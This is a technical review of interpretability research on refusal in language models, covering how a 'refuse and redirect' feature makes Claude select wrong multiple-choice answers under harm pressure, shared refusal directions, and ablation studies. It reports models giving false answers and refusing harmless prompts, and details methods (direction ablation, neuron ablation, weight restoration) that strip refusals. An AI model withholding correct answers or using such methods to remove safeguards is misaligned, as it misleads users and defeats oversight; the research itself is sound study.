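Kamath and colleagues applied the formula to a question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as the options. "Correct answer" features were active on the option 1945, and other features at the query position represented the need to answer a multiple-choice question. A fairly small set of heads has positive weights for this combination, so those heads attended to 1945 and copied its letter forward. When the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features on 1945 and added them to another option, the effect on the model's answer supported this account.

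The heads also attend to correct answers to some degree in any context, because the query-side bias interacts with the "correct answer" features too. How the model identifies 1945 as correct is less clear. Features for the date and for the end of the war both contribute, but error nodes hide the rest of the computation.

There is some evidence that "correct answer" features can't be the whole explanation, at least in other models. If the options come before the question, the model can't yet mark any of them as correct when it reads them. Yet *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* found that three Llama 3 models used nearly the same heads in either order. This is compatible with the steering result in Claude, where the question came first, and the post accepts that such features may help in that case. The same heads could also use different information in the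 two formats. Still, the Llama result is a reason to expect that answer-selecting heads respond to more than one kind of marker.

### How a penalty changes the choice

A head's scores become attention through the softmax function, which makes the positions compete:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{k'} e^{s_{k'}}}$$

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a head scores the correct one of two options at 2.0 and the incorrect one at 0.5. The correct option then gets 82% of the attention. If another pair of features subtracts 2.0 from the correct option's score, that score falls to 0 and the correct option gets only 38%. The "correct answer" feature still contributes as much as before, but the head now copies more from the wrong option.

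The penalty matters because it applies to only one option. If both options lost 2.0, the scores would be 0 and −1.5, and the correct option would get 82% again.

### Where the right answer gets lost

Anthropic's researchers considered three explanations for the wrong answers, one of which was that the harmful context changes which answer the model represents as correct. If so, the "correct answer" feature should be more active on the wrong option. Under harm pressure the feature became less active on correct answers, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the correct option than on the incorrect one. Wang and colleagues used a similar feature in the same model to build a detector, which perfectly identified the false answers in their own harm-pressure questions. The feature is only a proxy for what the model knows, but this evidence suggests that the model usually still knows the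 correct answer.

The heads often attended more to the incorrect option and carried its letter forward, so the problem arises during selection or earlier. If the heads still selected the correct answer and a later component, such as the last MLP block, flipped it, their attention should look normal.

That left the possibility that refusal features interfere with the heads themselves. Splitting the attention scores into feature pairs showed that the usual positive interaction between "need an answer" and "correct answer" was still present. Under harm pressure, though, refusal features on the query side also interacted negatively with harm-detection features on the key side. The two options received similar attention, and the incorrect one often received slightly more.

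One question that prompted the study was whether the model withholds answers strategically, by reasoning in several steps about what to hide. This kind of interference doesn't require such reasoning. Wang and colleagues call the wrong answers lies, but their definition requires only that the model believes the statement is false, not that it intends to deceive.

### The "refuse and redirect" feature

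One refusal feature stood out because it interacted strongly and negatively with features on the key side. On a broad collection of text, it activates where the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative, so Anthropic's researchers named it "refuse and redirect". They then steered this feature and a harm-detection feature while the model answered the 129 questions:

| Condition | Accuracy |
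|---|---|
| No harmful statement | 100% |
| Harmful statement | 48.1% |
| Harmful statement, "refuse and redirect" suppressed | 93% |
| Harmful statement, harm detection increased on the incorrect answer | 81% |
| Harmful statement, harm detection suppressed on the correct answer | Not consistently restored |

Suppressing "refuse and redirect" undid most of the effect, and attention in the answer-selecting heads moved back towards the correct option. Changing the feature only on the query side of some middle-layer heads worked just as well, which is strong evidence that the feature acts by changing where those heads attend.

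It isn't clear why 7% of the answers stayed wrong. The "correct answer" feature also failed to pick out the right option in 7% of cases, but Anthropic doesn't report whether these are the same questions. If they are, the model may have failed to identify the right answer on them, so restoring attention wouldn't help.

The formula also suggests a reason to be careful with the 93%. If steering pushed the feature's activity below zero, its negative weights would raise the scores of positions with harm-detection features. Steering would then remove the heads' bias against harmful-looking options and add a bias toward them. Setting the feature to zero would more cleanly test how much of the lost accuracy it accounts for.

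### Avoiding the harmful option

The "refuse and redirect" feature barely interacts with the "correct answer" feature directly. To judge the strength of such interactions, the researchers measured them for 1,000 random pairs of features in a typical answer-selecting head. The interaction between "refuse and redirect" and harm detection was 3.4 standard deviations below the average. This is strongly negative, but less surprising than it would be for a pair chosen in advance, because the researchers had singled out this feature for its negative interactions.

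The heads therefore seem to avoid whichever option looks harmful, which in these questions is likely to be the correct answer. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user who wants to steal a neighbour's WiFi password asks which tool works best. The options are a signal booster and an attack on the network. A head that avoids the harmful-looking option will select the booster, even if nothing in the model marks the attack as information to conceal.

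If this is right, harm pressure should do little to lower accuracy on questions whose *incorrect* option sounds more dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report a test with such questions, but one of its experiments was an artificial version. Increasing harm detection on the incorrect answer made that option look more harmful to the model, and accuracy rose from 48.1% to 81%. The invented example would predict this rise if both options received a similar penalty.

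By the same reasoning, suppressing harm detection on the correct answer should remove the penalty and restore accuracy. It didn't do so consistently, and nobody has explained why. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the model may assess harm using many features across many layers, so that suppressing one feature leaves most of the assessment in place. The 81% result partly fits this suggestion, since it required steering at more and earlier layers than suppressing "refuse and redirect" did. Adding a signal also had more effect than removing one in the earlier experiments on refusal heads.

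Error terms also interact with "refuse and redirect", in ways the researchers haven't worked out. Part of the penalty may therefore come from information that no feature in the dictionary represents, and that information could concern something other than harm. The query side is explained much more completely than what it responds to.

### Evidence from other models and requests

Anthropic asks readers to treat these results like preliminary experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The evidence for the mechanism also comes from one model and one artificial task, in which the model withholds an answer but doesn't write a refusal.

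The behaviour also occurs outside Claude. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses 146 items to test whether monitors can detect when Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from another company, has changed its answer under harm pressure. However, nobody has looked for the same feature interactions in Qwen. Datasets of this kind can also be unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) checked a public harm-pressure dataset for Llama 3.3 70B by asking a model trained only to be helpful whether it agreed with the answers marked as correct. It disagreed on 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. The checking model can make mistakes too, but some of the supposed lies may be true answers to questions whose marked answers are wrong. Anthropic's dataset is less likely to have this problem because Claude agreed with every marked answer when the harmful statement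 was absent.

To find out whether the mechanism applies to other requests, Anthropic's researchers looked for other features that interact negatively with "refuse and redirect" in the answer-selecting heads. They found one that responds to users listing medical symptoms. When a user describes symptoms and wants a diagnosis, the model typically declines and recommends seeing a doctor. Similar interactions seem to explain at least part of why the model doesn't attend to the symptoms by default.

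The model behaved similarly when a user asked for help with fraud, such as writing a fake invoice, and it offered a template for a legitimate one. In both cases the model writes an ordinary reply without using the content that would answer the request. The multiple-choice task may therefore be a simple instance of something the model does often, but these are brief observations without accuracy figures.

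### What the heads do on ordinary text

Answering multiple-choice questions is a narrow task, and it would be odd for a model to have attention heads that do nothing else. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) therefore examines an answer-selecting head from Anthropic's earlier work on a wide range of text. The paper shows examples from the passages that activate the head most, and none of them is a multiple-choice question.

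Researchers found that an answer-selecting head copies content from the position it attends to, and that where it attends follows a common pattern. Features on the key side mark some content as relevant, and features on the query side indicate that the model is about to produce content with that mark. In a multiple-choice question, the marked content is the correct answer. In other examples, it is the label for a text's sentiment or the next speaker in a dialogue.

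Each task uses its own features. For example, the feature for needing a multiple-choice answer is never active together with the one that marks sentiment. The head might therefore have many separate jobs that merely look alike. To test this, Luger and colleagues checked which features the head treats as similar to "correct answer". The closest matches also marked relevant content of various kinds, even though the model's residual stream represents them almost independently.

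Another head, which the researchers studied for its role in tracking line width, appears to have three unrelated jobs. It also links the parts of years and the parts of long words, and the features it treats as similar to a year feature are all about years. By contrast, the researchers' best guess is that the answer-selecting head has a single general job, but they "aren't fully convinced", having examined only a handful of examples.

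The head may have a single general job, which would explain how "refuse and redirect" can affect such different replies. If the head helps the model choose which earlier content to use next, a feature that steers it away from harmful content could keep that content out of many kinds of answers. But Luger and colleagues didn't test refusals, so this connection is an inference from two separate studies.

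### Which part is specific to refusal

Answer-selecting heads are the clearest example in refusal research so far of components shared between refusal and ordinary tasks. Researchers have used interventions to test the heads' normal role in selecting answers, and the same heads do this badly when a refusal feature is active. This is stronger evidence than the overlap between component lists in studies of circuit reuse, because it shows how refusal changes answer selection.

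The query-side feature looks much more specific to declining requests. It is active when the model refuses and offers something else, and suppressing it restores answers without changing the heads' weights. The feature resembles a thin gate, but it keeps content out of an answer, whereas a gate in the usual sense would start a refusal. The study doesn't show whether the feature also helps produce an opening such as "I apologize".

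The feature may not be limited to harmful requests. It seems to affect how the model handles lists of symptoms, which users usually send without meaning harm. It may represent something closer to "answer a different question from the one the user asked". Its label is also based largely on the texts that activate it, and the same kind of evidence made the "bomb" feature look more specialised than it was. Anthropic doesn't report what else changes when the feature is suppressed, so its selectivity is unknown.

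Harm pressure doesn't affect the base model, which answers all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statement. Whatever makes the heads attend less to harmful content in this task has a visible effect only after pretraining. Later training may have created the feature and its negative interactions, but the researchers leave open the possibility that the mechanism already existed in the base model and that later training extended it to new contexts.

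## How refusals are worded and what they share with "I don't know"

Claude 3.5 Haiku tends to open with "I apologize" both when a request is harmful and when it doesn't know the answer to a question. If the same components produce both openings, some of the components used for refusing are also used for ordinary question answering, where admitting ignorance is often the right response. The rest of a refusal is ordinary prose, which the model has to make grammatical as it does any other text.

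### Declining by default

Language models are prone to hallucination, or stating plausible but made-up facts, because pretraining rewards a good guess. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual conversational format, and it continued with "pickleball". When they posed it as a user's question, the model apologised and said it couldn't find a record of a sports figure with that name.

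In the attribution graph for the start of this apology, features for sport promote the name of a sport, while "can't answer" features promote the apology. The "can't answer" features are typically active when the assistant disputes the premise of a question or says it has too little information. They get direct input from features that are active in user-assistant conversations in general, so they seem to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, increase this activity.

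To answer a question, the model has to turn off the "can't answer" features. For a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 0.8, the conversational format contributes 1.0, and an unfamiliar name contributes 0.5. For Batkin the total is 1.5, so the feature is active. For Jordan the name contributes nothing and the known-entity features subtract 0.9, which leaves 0.1, so the feature stays at zero.

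An earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), found sparse autoencoder features that are active almost only on known entities or on unknown ones. Strengthening a known-entity feature during a question about a made-up athlete made a hallucinated answer more likely. Lindsey and colleagues saw a similar effect in Claude. Strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with a word like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

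Switching on the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan. This may still fit the account, since the known-entity features were presumably still inhibiting the "can't answer" features. In the invented example, adding 0.5 for an unfamiliar name would raise Jordan's total only to 0.6, below the threshold. Even the successful interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

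The switch also seems to respond to whether a name is familiar, which isn't the same as whether the model can answer correctly. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When the question was about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, the model replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper, but activating the known-answer features made it invent one.

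In these graphs, harmful content triggers a refusal, whereas the "can't answer" response is active unless familiar content suppresses it. Both routes take input from features for the conversational format and promote "I", but Lindsey and colleagues describe the features in between as separate groups. Researchers need to compare the two routes on closely matched prompts to find out how much they share.

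### A common direction for harm and ignorance

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of refusal in three open chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They also trained a second version of each model, first to decline questions beyond its knowledge and then to decline unsafe requests.

The data consists of 213 sets of four similarly worded prompts. In the worked example, a user asks for the phone number of a character in an invented novel, a named neighbour, the Library of Congress, or an apartment building's management office. A model should decline to give the character's number because it doesn't exist, and the neighbour's because it is private. It should answer the other two questions, which serve as controls. The researchers kept only the sets on which all six models behaved as intended.

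They computed a refusal direction of length one for each kind, $\hat{d}_K$ for knowledge and $\hat{d}_S$ for safety, by comparing the refused prompts with their matched controls. The common direction lies halfway between them:

$$\hat{d}_{\text{common}} = \frac{\hat{d}_K + \hat{d}_S}{\lVert \hat{d}_K + \hat{d}_S \rVert}$$

Subtracting each direction's projection onto the common direction leaves a remainder that is specific to that kind of refusal. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. Each had a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on the common direction and a remainder of length 0.32 to 0.39.

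The projections sound more impressive than the cosine similarity but add no information, because they can be calculated from it. If two directions have cosine similarity $c$, each has a projection of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ onto the direction halfway between them. Even two orthogonal directions, where $c = 0$, would each have a projection of 0.71.

Some of the similarity may also come from how the researchers built the prompts. In the worked example, both refused prompts name a person and both controls name an institution, and the instructions for writing controls recommend public institutions for both kinds. A representation of "individual rather than institution" could therefore appear in both directions even if it were unrelated to refusing. Son and colleagues checked whether similar wording explained the results, but they compared the internal states themselves, not the differences between refused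 prompts and controls. More reassuringly, a separate set of 125 matched prompts based on a public benchmark gave a cosine similarity of 0.76 in a newer Qwen model.

The researchers also trained probes to separate refused prompts from controls, then tested each probe on the other kind of refusal. Guessing would score 50%. Across the six models, accuracy was:

| Probe trained on | Tested on knowledge refusals | Tested on safety refusals |
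|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusals | 95–96% | 58–63% |
| Safety refusals | 80–86% | 82–86% |

A probe trained on safety refusals works about as well on knowledge refusals as on new safety refusals, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals does only slightly better than guessing on safety refusals. The asymmetry also appeared in two newer models and when the researchers reversed the order of the additional training. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the common component, while knowledge refusals depend more on a later assessment of whether the question is answerable.

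A simpler explanation is that the knowledge prompts contain an easier cue. Many of them mention something invented, so a probe could score well just by detecting unfamiliar names. Claude has features for unfamiliar names, and a probe that relied on similar information would be of little use for requests about real people. Each probe also learns a threshold and a direction, and a badly placed threshold lowers accuracy even when the direction carries over. The probes therefore show that the two kinds of refusal have something in common, but they are weaker evidence about which kind depends on it more.

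### From a reason to the words for it

Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. At every layer, they measured how far each kind of refusal moved the model's state along the knowledge-specific direction from the last layer. For both kinds, this movement stayed near zero through most of the network, and the two diverged only in the final layers.

To interpret these late signals, they used the logit lens, which converts an internal state directly into word scores. The common direction raised the scores of words like "sorry" and "regret" and lowered those of "yes", "sure" and "certainly". The difference between the two directions separated words on the knowledge side ("presently" and "based") from words on the safety side ("illegal" and "privacy").

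This supports the idea that the two kinds of refusal share some output machinery and differ in the reason they give. However, I expect the order of events to be less simple, because a model must detect an unknown name or a harmful aim before it has grounds to decline. The asymmetry between the probes was also present from the early layers. The model may represent the reason much earlier in another form, with only the vocabulary for it appearing late. The researchers found a similar late pattern with reference directions from other layers, but their measure doesn't correct for how internal states usually grow in size from layer to layer.

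They then looked for attention heads that write the common direction. In the further-trained Llama and Qwen models, the five highest-scoring heads were mostly in the last fifth of the network, while in Gemma they were spread over early and middle layers. In all three models, ablating these five heads lowered the projection onto the common direction more than ablating random heads did. Patching the heads' activity into control prompts raised it.

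The researchers chose these heads for their contribution to the common direction, so some drop in the projection was to be expected. They measured only the projection, not whether the models stopped refusing, and they warn that the heads aren't a complete causal circuit. Earlier experiments found that models often keep refusing after refusal heads are removed, so these five may not be necessary for refusal.

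Adding either direction made the models decline more of the harmless controls. The effect was large in Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. In a published example, adding the knowledge-specific part shifted the stated reason towards uncertainty, and adding the safety-specific part shifted it towards safety.

### Distinct directions with similar effects

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) found much less overlap in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. They computed directions in Qwen3-4B for harm, missing knowledge (questions about fictional entities) and ambiguity, each from 64 pairs of prompts that differ in one part, such as a real novel and an invented one. They compared the directions at the layers where each worked best. The harm direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 with the missing-knowledge direction and 0.09 with the ambiguity direction.

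The choice of prompts probably explains some of the gap between 0.19 and Son and colleagues' 0.70 or more. Son and colleagues matched the topic across both kinds of refusal, whereas Itai and colleagues took their knowledge prompts from trivia questions and their harm prompts from instructions. Differences in subject and format can make two directions look less alike, and using institutions as controls for both can have the opposite effect. The models and layers also differ, so neither figure cleanly measures how much the two kinds of refusal share.

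The harm and ambiguity directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.19, but subtracting either one affected the behaviour associated with the other. When asked about a film character who doesn't exist, the model normally expressed uncertainty, but when Itai and colleagues subtracted the harm direction, it invented an actress who had played the character. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model less likely to decline questions about fictional entities, but barely affected its refusals of harmful requests.

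A small overlap may be enough to produce such effects. The researchers subtracted 16 units along the harm direction, and 19% of that is about 3 units along the knowledge direction. They report noticeable effects from directions at small strengths, and the smallest they tested were 2 and 4. The invented actress is therefore consistent with two mostly separate signals that happen to overlap slightly, and doesn't require a common mechanism for declining. (The calculation is rough, because the 0.19 compares directions from different layers.)

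*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) widened the comparison to 11 categories, including several types of unsafe request, incomplete questions, questions that treat the model as human and requests beyond its abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for these categories mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, though a few pairs were nearly unrelated.

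Steering along any of the 11 directions nevertheless made Gemma refuse almost everything. The unaltered model refused half of the test prompts. With steering, it refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of those it should answer. Steering this strong leaves little room for the directions to differ, but the researchers also saw similar trends at lower strengths.

The directions differed more in the wording they produced. The direction from questions that treat the model as human produced replies stressing that it isn't. The direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the safety directions produced replies that mentioned harm, illegality or moral objections.

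Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to examine features on the token just before the reply. A small core of features separated refused prompts from answered ones in all 11 categories, while many others did so in only one or a few. Some of the core features got harm-related labels when the researchers examined them with one dataset, and labels about the model's abilities with another. Labelling these features from harmful requests alone would have made them look more specialised than they are, the same problem that affected the "bomb" feature in Claude.

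Ablation gave less consistent results. In Gemma, removing the direction for any one category reversed at most 14% of refusals on a pooled test set, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 81%. But in Qwen-7B-Chat, removing one of the single-category directions reversed 74%. The paper also reports that removing a safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals and left refusal rates of about 30% to 50% for the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the pooled results, in which removing the main safety direction reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals across the three models.

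Refusals for harm and for ignorance thus seem to share some late features that favour declining and the words used to do it, while separate features supply the reason. The size of this overlap is uncertain. Components that serve both kinds of refusal would count as shared with ordinary answering, because admitting ignorance is part of it. But they could still be specialised for declining in general, and none of these comparisons tests whether they also help the model write replies in which it doesn't decline anything.

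### Finishing a refusal that has already begun

After the opening words of a refusal, the model uses components that look much less specialised. In one example from Anthropic's April 2025 update, Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to the spaced-out question about detecting a bomb by declining to give advice about "creating" explosives.

The researchers built an attribution graph for the word "creating". They interpret it as showing that, after the model wrote "I do not provide", the next words had to name something it would refuse to provide, and that features for the topic and features for refusal together promoted a verb about making explosives. "Creating" describes a plausible thing to refuse, even though it misdescribes the question.

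To test this, they set groups of features to minus ten times their normal activity and let the model continue the sentence:

| Suppressed group | Activity of the features for saying "making" | What the model then declined to provide |
|---|---|---|
| "Say bomb" | Fell to 1% of normal | Advice on identifying or detecting specific people or groups |
| "Assistant refusing" | Fell to zero | Advice on bomb detection |

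Without the "say bomb" features, the model named something on a different subject that it would also normally refuse. Without the "assistant refusing" features, it kept the subject and described the question accurately, although it doesn't normally refuse to discuss bomb detection. The model seems to need both groups to produce the original wording. Minus ten times is a strong intervention, and the update presents all of this as preliminary, but the two replies changed differently, as the interpretation predicts.

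The "say bomb" features are probably general-purpose, since a model also uses the word in news reports and history essays. The pressure to complete the sentence is even more general, because "I do not provide" needs an object in any context. Once the model has written those words, any grammatical continuation has to be a refusal of something. A model can therefore misstate what it is refusing even when it has read the request correctly, because it wrote the opening first.

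### When a late refusal begins

The same pressure can also delay a refusal. It delayed Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of the request disguised by a word puzzle until the second sentence of the reply. The attribution graphs for several words early in that reply showed mainly copying and grammar, with no strong path towards refusing.

The chance of a refusal changed with the grammar as the first sentence went on. After the model had restated the request in its own words, it had only about a 5% chance of breaking off with "I" and refusing. Slightly later, about 30% of its completions ended the sentence in vague terms that included a refusal. Once it started giving specifics, it almost always continued to the end of the sentence or clause. A small change to the puzzle's wording, however, made a refusal likely at the earlier point.

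The late refusal opened with "However". In the graph for that word, harmful-request features combined with "new sentence" features, which are active on tokens such as full stops. Another group of refusal features suppressed "However" and promoted a direct refusal beginning with "I". Features for sentence structure therefore helped determine whether the model opened with "However" or "I".

The new-sentence features also affected whether the model refused at all. When Lindsey and colleagues set these features to zero and kept the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly dropped "However" and refused directly. When they let attention respond to the change, the model continued to comply. The features must therefore help start the refusal by changing where some heads attend, a step that attribution graphs leave out.

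Features that mark the end of a sentence presumably serve all kinds of writing. Claude 3.5 Haiku also relies on boundaries between pieces of text in tasks unrelated to refusal. When it writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words are active on the line break before the second line. Steering them there changes the last word of that line, but steering them at other positions has no effect. Harmful-request features are also often active on the line breaks between a user's request and the reply. The model may generally use boundaries to determine what comes next, although nobody has tested whether rhymes and late refusals depend on the same attention heads.

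### What a graph of the first word explains

Most of the graphs of direct refusals explain why the model produced the token "I". They also capture some of what causes the model to refuse, since ablating features from the bleach-and-ammonia graph could bypass the refusal.

The experiment with new-sentence features shows that choosing to refuse is separate from choosing the word "I". The intervention changed only the opening of the refusal when attention was held fixed, but it prevented the refusal when attention was free to change. Because a graph always holds attention fixed, in this case it explained the wording but left out the mechanism that determined whether the model would refuse.

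Replies sometimes open with a refusal and then answer the request, or open by agreeing and then don't answer. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the ways that models decline, therefore judges compliance by whether the reply carries out the request, regardless of any stated refusal or agreement. When the two conflict, a graph of the opening words would explain a statement that the rest of the reply contradicts.

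*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) suggests that a model can learn to withhold harmful help without learning to open with a fixed apology. The paper divides the refusals used in safety training into a stock statement of refusal and an explanation of the reason. Training on the explanations alone reduced refusals of harmless requests and kept safety at a comparable level. The stock statements seem to have encouraged the models to rely on superficial cues. These results describe behaviour and don't show which components changed.

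A graph for "I" is therefore best at explaining how a state that favours declining becomes an opening phrase. It explains less about why the model entered that state, especially when error nodes hide the path back to the request, as they did when a user spaced out the letters of "bomb" and asked how to make one. Researchers can get closer to the decision by tracing the causes of an internal feature instead of a word. Lindsey and colleagues did this for the "can't answer" features on the question about Michael Jordan, where the model wrote no apology to trace. Doing the same for refusals of harmful requests requires choosing a feature that represents the decision, and none of the several dozen influential refusal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku is an obvious choice.

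## What happens to other abilities when refusal components are changed

If a model uses some of the same components to refuse harmful requests and to give ordinary answers, changing those components should make some ordinary answers worse. Researchers who remove a refusal signal usually report almost no decline, which suggests that refusal can be separated from the model's other abilities. Researchers who strengthen refusal report a decline more often. These results are compatible, partly because strengthening a signal disturbs the model's processing of ordinary prompts much more than removing it does.

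Much of the evidence comes from three standard tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K has school math problems. IFEval checks whether replies follow instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit.

### Small losses from removing refusal

When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from chat models, the scores of all models except Qwen 7B and Yi 34B stayed within the 99% confidence intervals of the originals.

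All five models in the main comparison got worse on TruthfulQA, a test about misconceptions and conspiracy theories. If the change had no real effect, this would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. Arditi and colleagues note that other researchers saw a drop on the same test after removing safeguards by fine-tuning. The drop therefore probably comes from the loss of refusals rather than from this particular way of removing them.

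Removing a direction leaves every component in place, so other abilities get worse only if they use that direction. Knowledge and mathematics apparently do in Phi-4-mini, where Siu and colleagues found large losses on both.

Ablating neurons is closer to a test of the components themselves. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for neurons that cause refusals in ten vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They used probes to find neurons whose activity differed between harmful requests that the model refused and safe requests that it answered. They then set each candidate to its average activity on safe requests and measured how far this lowered the probability of opening with a refusal. A neuron counted only if its effect stood out from the effects of 300 control neurons. (They use "neuron" broadly, for single channels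 in attention outputs as well as in MLP blocks.)

Other neurons can compensate for a missing one, so the researchers repeated the search twice while holding the neurons already found at their safe averages. The first round found only 38% to 78% of the final set. This suggests refusal has backup neurons, although the later rounds may also have picked up neurons that the first round was too limited to test.

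The search found 48 to 130 neurons per model, roughly 0.01% of the total. Ablating them together lowered refusal rates by 9 to 33 percentage points on new requests from the same sources and 2 to 21 points on requests from a different source. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models for which Li and colleagues completed the test.

Qwen3-VL-2B is the clearest case. On a separate set of harmful requests, it refused 93% before the ablation and 6% after, while its MMLU score went from 50.8% to 51.1%. This suggests that the model doesn't need those neurons to vary in order to answer exam questions.

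### Why a small loss can mislead

Other abilities may have declined so little partly because of how Li and colleagues ablated the neurons. Suppose a neuron's activity is always close to 2 on safe requests and 6 on harmful ones. Fixing it at 2 removes the refusal signal but barely changes anything on an exam question, even if later components depend on the neuron being at 2. Setting it to zero would show whether they do. The researchers avoided zero because it can push a model into a state it never normally reaches, which might disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to refusal. Their method is therefore reasonable for finding a refusal signal, but it can miss other functions a neuron has.

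In some models, the neurons also seem to control the wording of refusals more than the decision to refuse. The researchers counted refusals both by searching for stock phrases and by asking another model to judge each reply. On the requests from a different source, ablating the neurons in Qwen3-VL-32B lowered the phrase count by 28.0 points but the judged refusal rate by only 4.5, so the model mostly kept refusing. Losing a few apologetic phrases shouldn't affect MMLU, so the model's stable score is weak evidence that reducing refusals leaves other abilities intact. This objection doesn't apply to the clearest case, Qwen3-VL-2B, where the two measures fell by 22.5 and 21.0 points.

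The format of a test can also hide losses. Arditi and colleagues ran their tests without the chat template, as a public leaderboard did at the time. Zhao and colleagues found that the model's representations of requests at the template tokens, just before the reply, group by whether the model refuses the request. If ordinary answers also depend on what the model computes at those tokens, a test without the template could miss damage to those answers.

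### Separating refusal from the rest of chat training

Chat training teaches a model both to follow instructions and to refuse. If researchers could undo the changes responsible for refusing and keep the rest, the two abilities would be separable in at least one sense.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, attempted this with two Llama chat models and the base models they came from. They learned a ranking of the weight changes by how much refusals depended on them, then restored the highest-ranked weights to their base values. The method is named after nested dolls because it learns sets of every size at once, and each larger set contains the smaller ones. To measure the effect on refusals, the researchers used StrongREJECT, which scores how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

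| Version of the model | StrongREJECT | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 2.6 | 81.0 | 74.7 | 69.1 |
| 1% of weights restored, Matryoshka ranking | 84.0 | 79.5 | 71.7 | 69.5 |
| 1% of weights restored, older ranking method | 59.5 | 76.5 | 47.5 | 67.8 |
| Base model | 52.7 | 4.0 | 27.5 | 67.6 |

With the Matryoshka ranking, restoring 1% of the weights removed most refusals. GSM8K and MMLU scores hardly changed, and the 3-point drop on IFEval is not much larger than the uncertainty in the scores. Restoring 2% of the weights in the smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, gave similar results.

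GSM8K and IFEval are good tests here because the base model does poorly on them. Even with a special prompt to make it respond like an assistant, it solved only 4% of the GSM8K mathematics problems and scored 27.5% on IFEval. Restoring the wrong weights could therefore have removed most of the chat model's ability to do these tasks.

MMLU is much less informative about chat training. Restoring *all* the weights would lower the score by only 1.5 points, so a steady MMLU score doesn't show that an intervention has preserved what chat training added. MMLU can still detect damage to knowledge from pretraining, which the vision-language study needed to rule out.

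The older ranking method chose the same number of weights, but it removed fewer refusals and lowered the IFEval score by 27 points. That result alone would have suggested that refusal is closely tied to following instructions. Researchers can show that refusal is separable by finding just one set of weights that they can change to remove refusals while preserving other abilities. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that refusal isn't separable, because they may have chosen the wrong set.

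The Matryoshka search didn't use any of the three capability tests, which makes its success more convincing. But its scorer rewarded helpful replies, so the search favoured sets of weights that left the model able to write them.

These results don't show that the model has dedicated refusal components. Restoring a neuron's weights doesn't disable the neuron, but returns it to whatever it did before chat training. A neuron could help the model read ordinary text both before and after chat training, with only a small adjustment from that training contributing to refusals. Arora and colleagues separated out only the adjustment. In a model of this size, 1% of the weights is still about 80 million.

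A poorly chosen removal can also do increasing damage for little gain. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Li and colleagues removed the directions at one layer that best separated harmful text requests from safe ones:

| Directions removed | Change in refusals (points) | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | −1.4% |
| 10 | −6 | +4.7% |
| 50 | −6 | +23% |
| 100 | −7 | +64% |

Removing directions beyond the first five barely affected refusals but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. The extra directions evidently carry information the model needs. It's less clear whether this information is specifically connected with harm, because the researchers tested how removing random directions affects refusals but not perplexity. Removing 50 random directions might raise perplexity just as much.

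### Costs of strengthening refusal

O'Brien and colleagues found that strengthening refusal features in a sparse autoencoder lowered a model's scores even on safe inputs. This could be because the features also contribute to ordinary answers, but there are at least two other explanations.

Strengthening a refusal signal changes the model's state on ordinary prompts more than removing it does. As an invented example, suppose the state has an average value of 10 along the refusal direction on harmful requests and 1 on harmless ones. Removing the direction changes the state by 1 on a typical harmless prompt. Adding the difference between the averages changes it by 9, so the model has to answer a harmless prompt with an internal state typical of a harmful one. Arditi and colleagues measured errors in predicting text and similarly concluded that removing the direction had fewer side effects than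 methods that add a fixed vector.

The same reasoning suggests that removing the refusal direction will harm other abilities more if the model's state is far from zero along that direction even on harmless prompts. Setting that component to zero then changes the state a lot on every prompt. This might be why Phi-4-mini lost so much ability, though nobody has tested that explanation.

The other possible explanation is that the model refuses more often. A model that declines to answer an exam question gets no marks for it, even if the components it needs to answer still work. Counting how many of its wrong answers are refusals would show how much of the drop in score comes from refusing.

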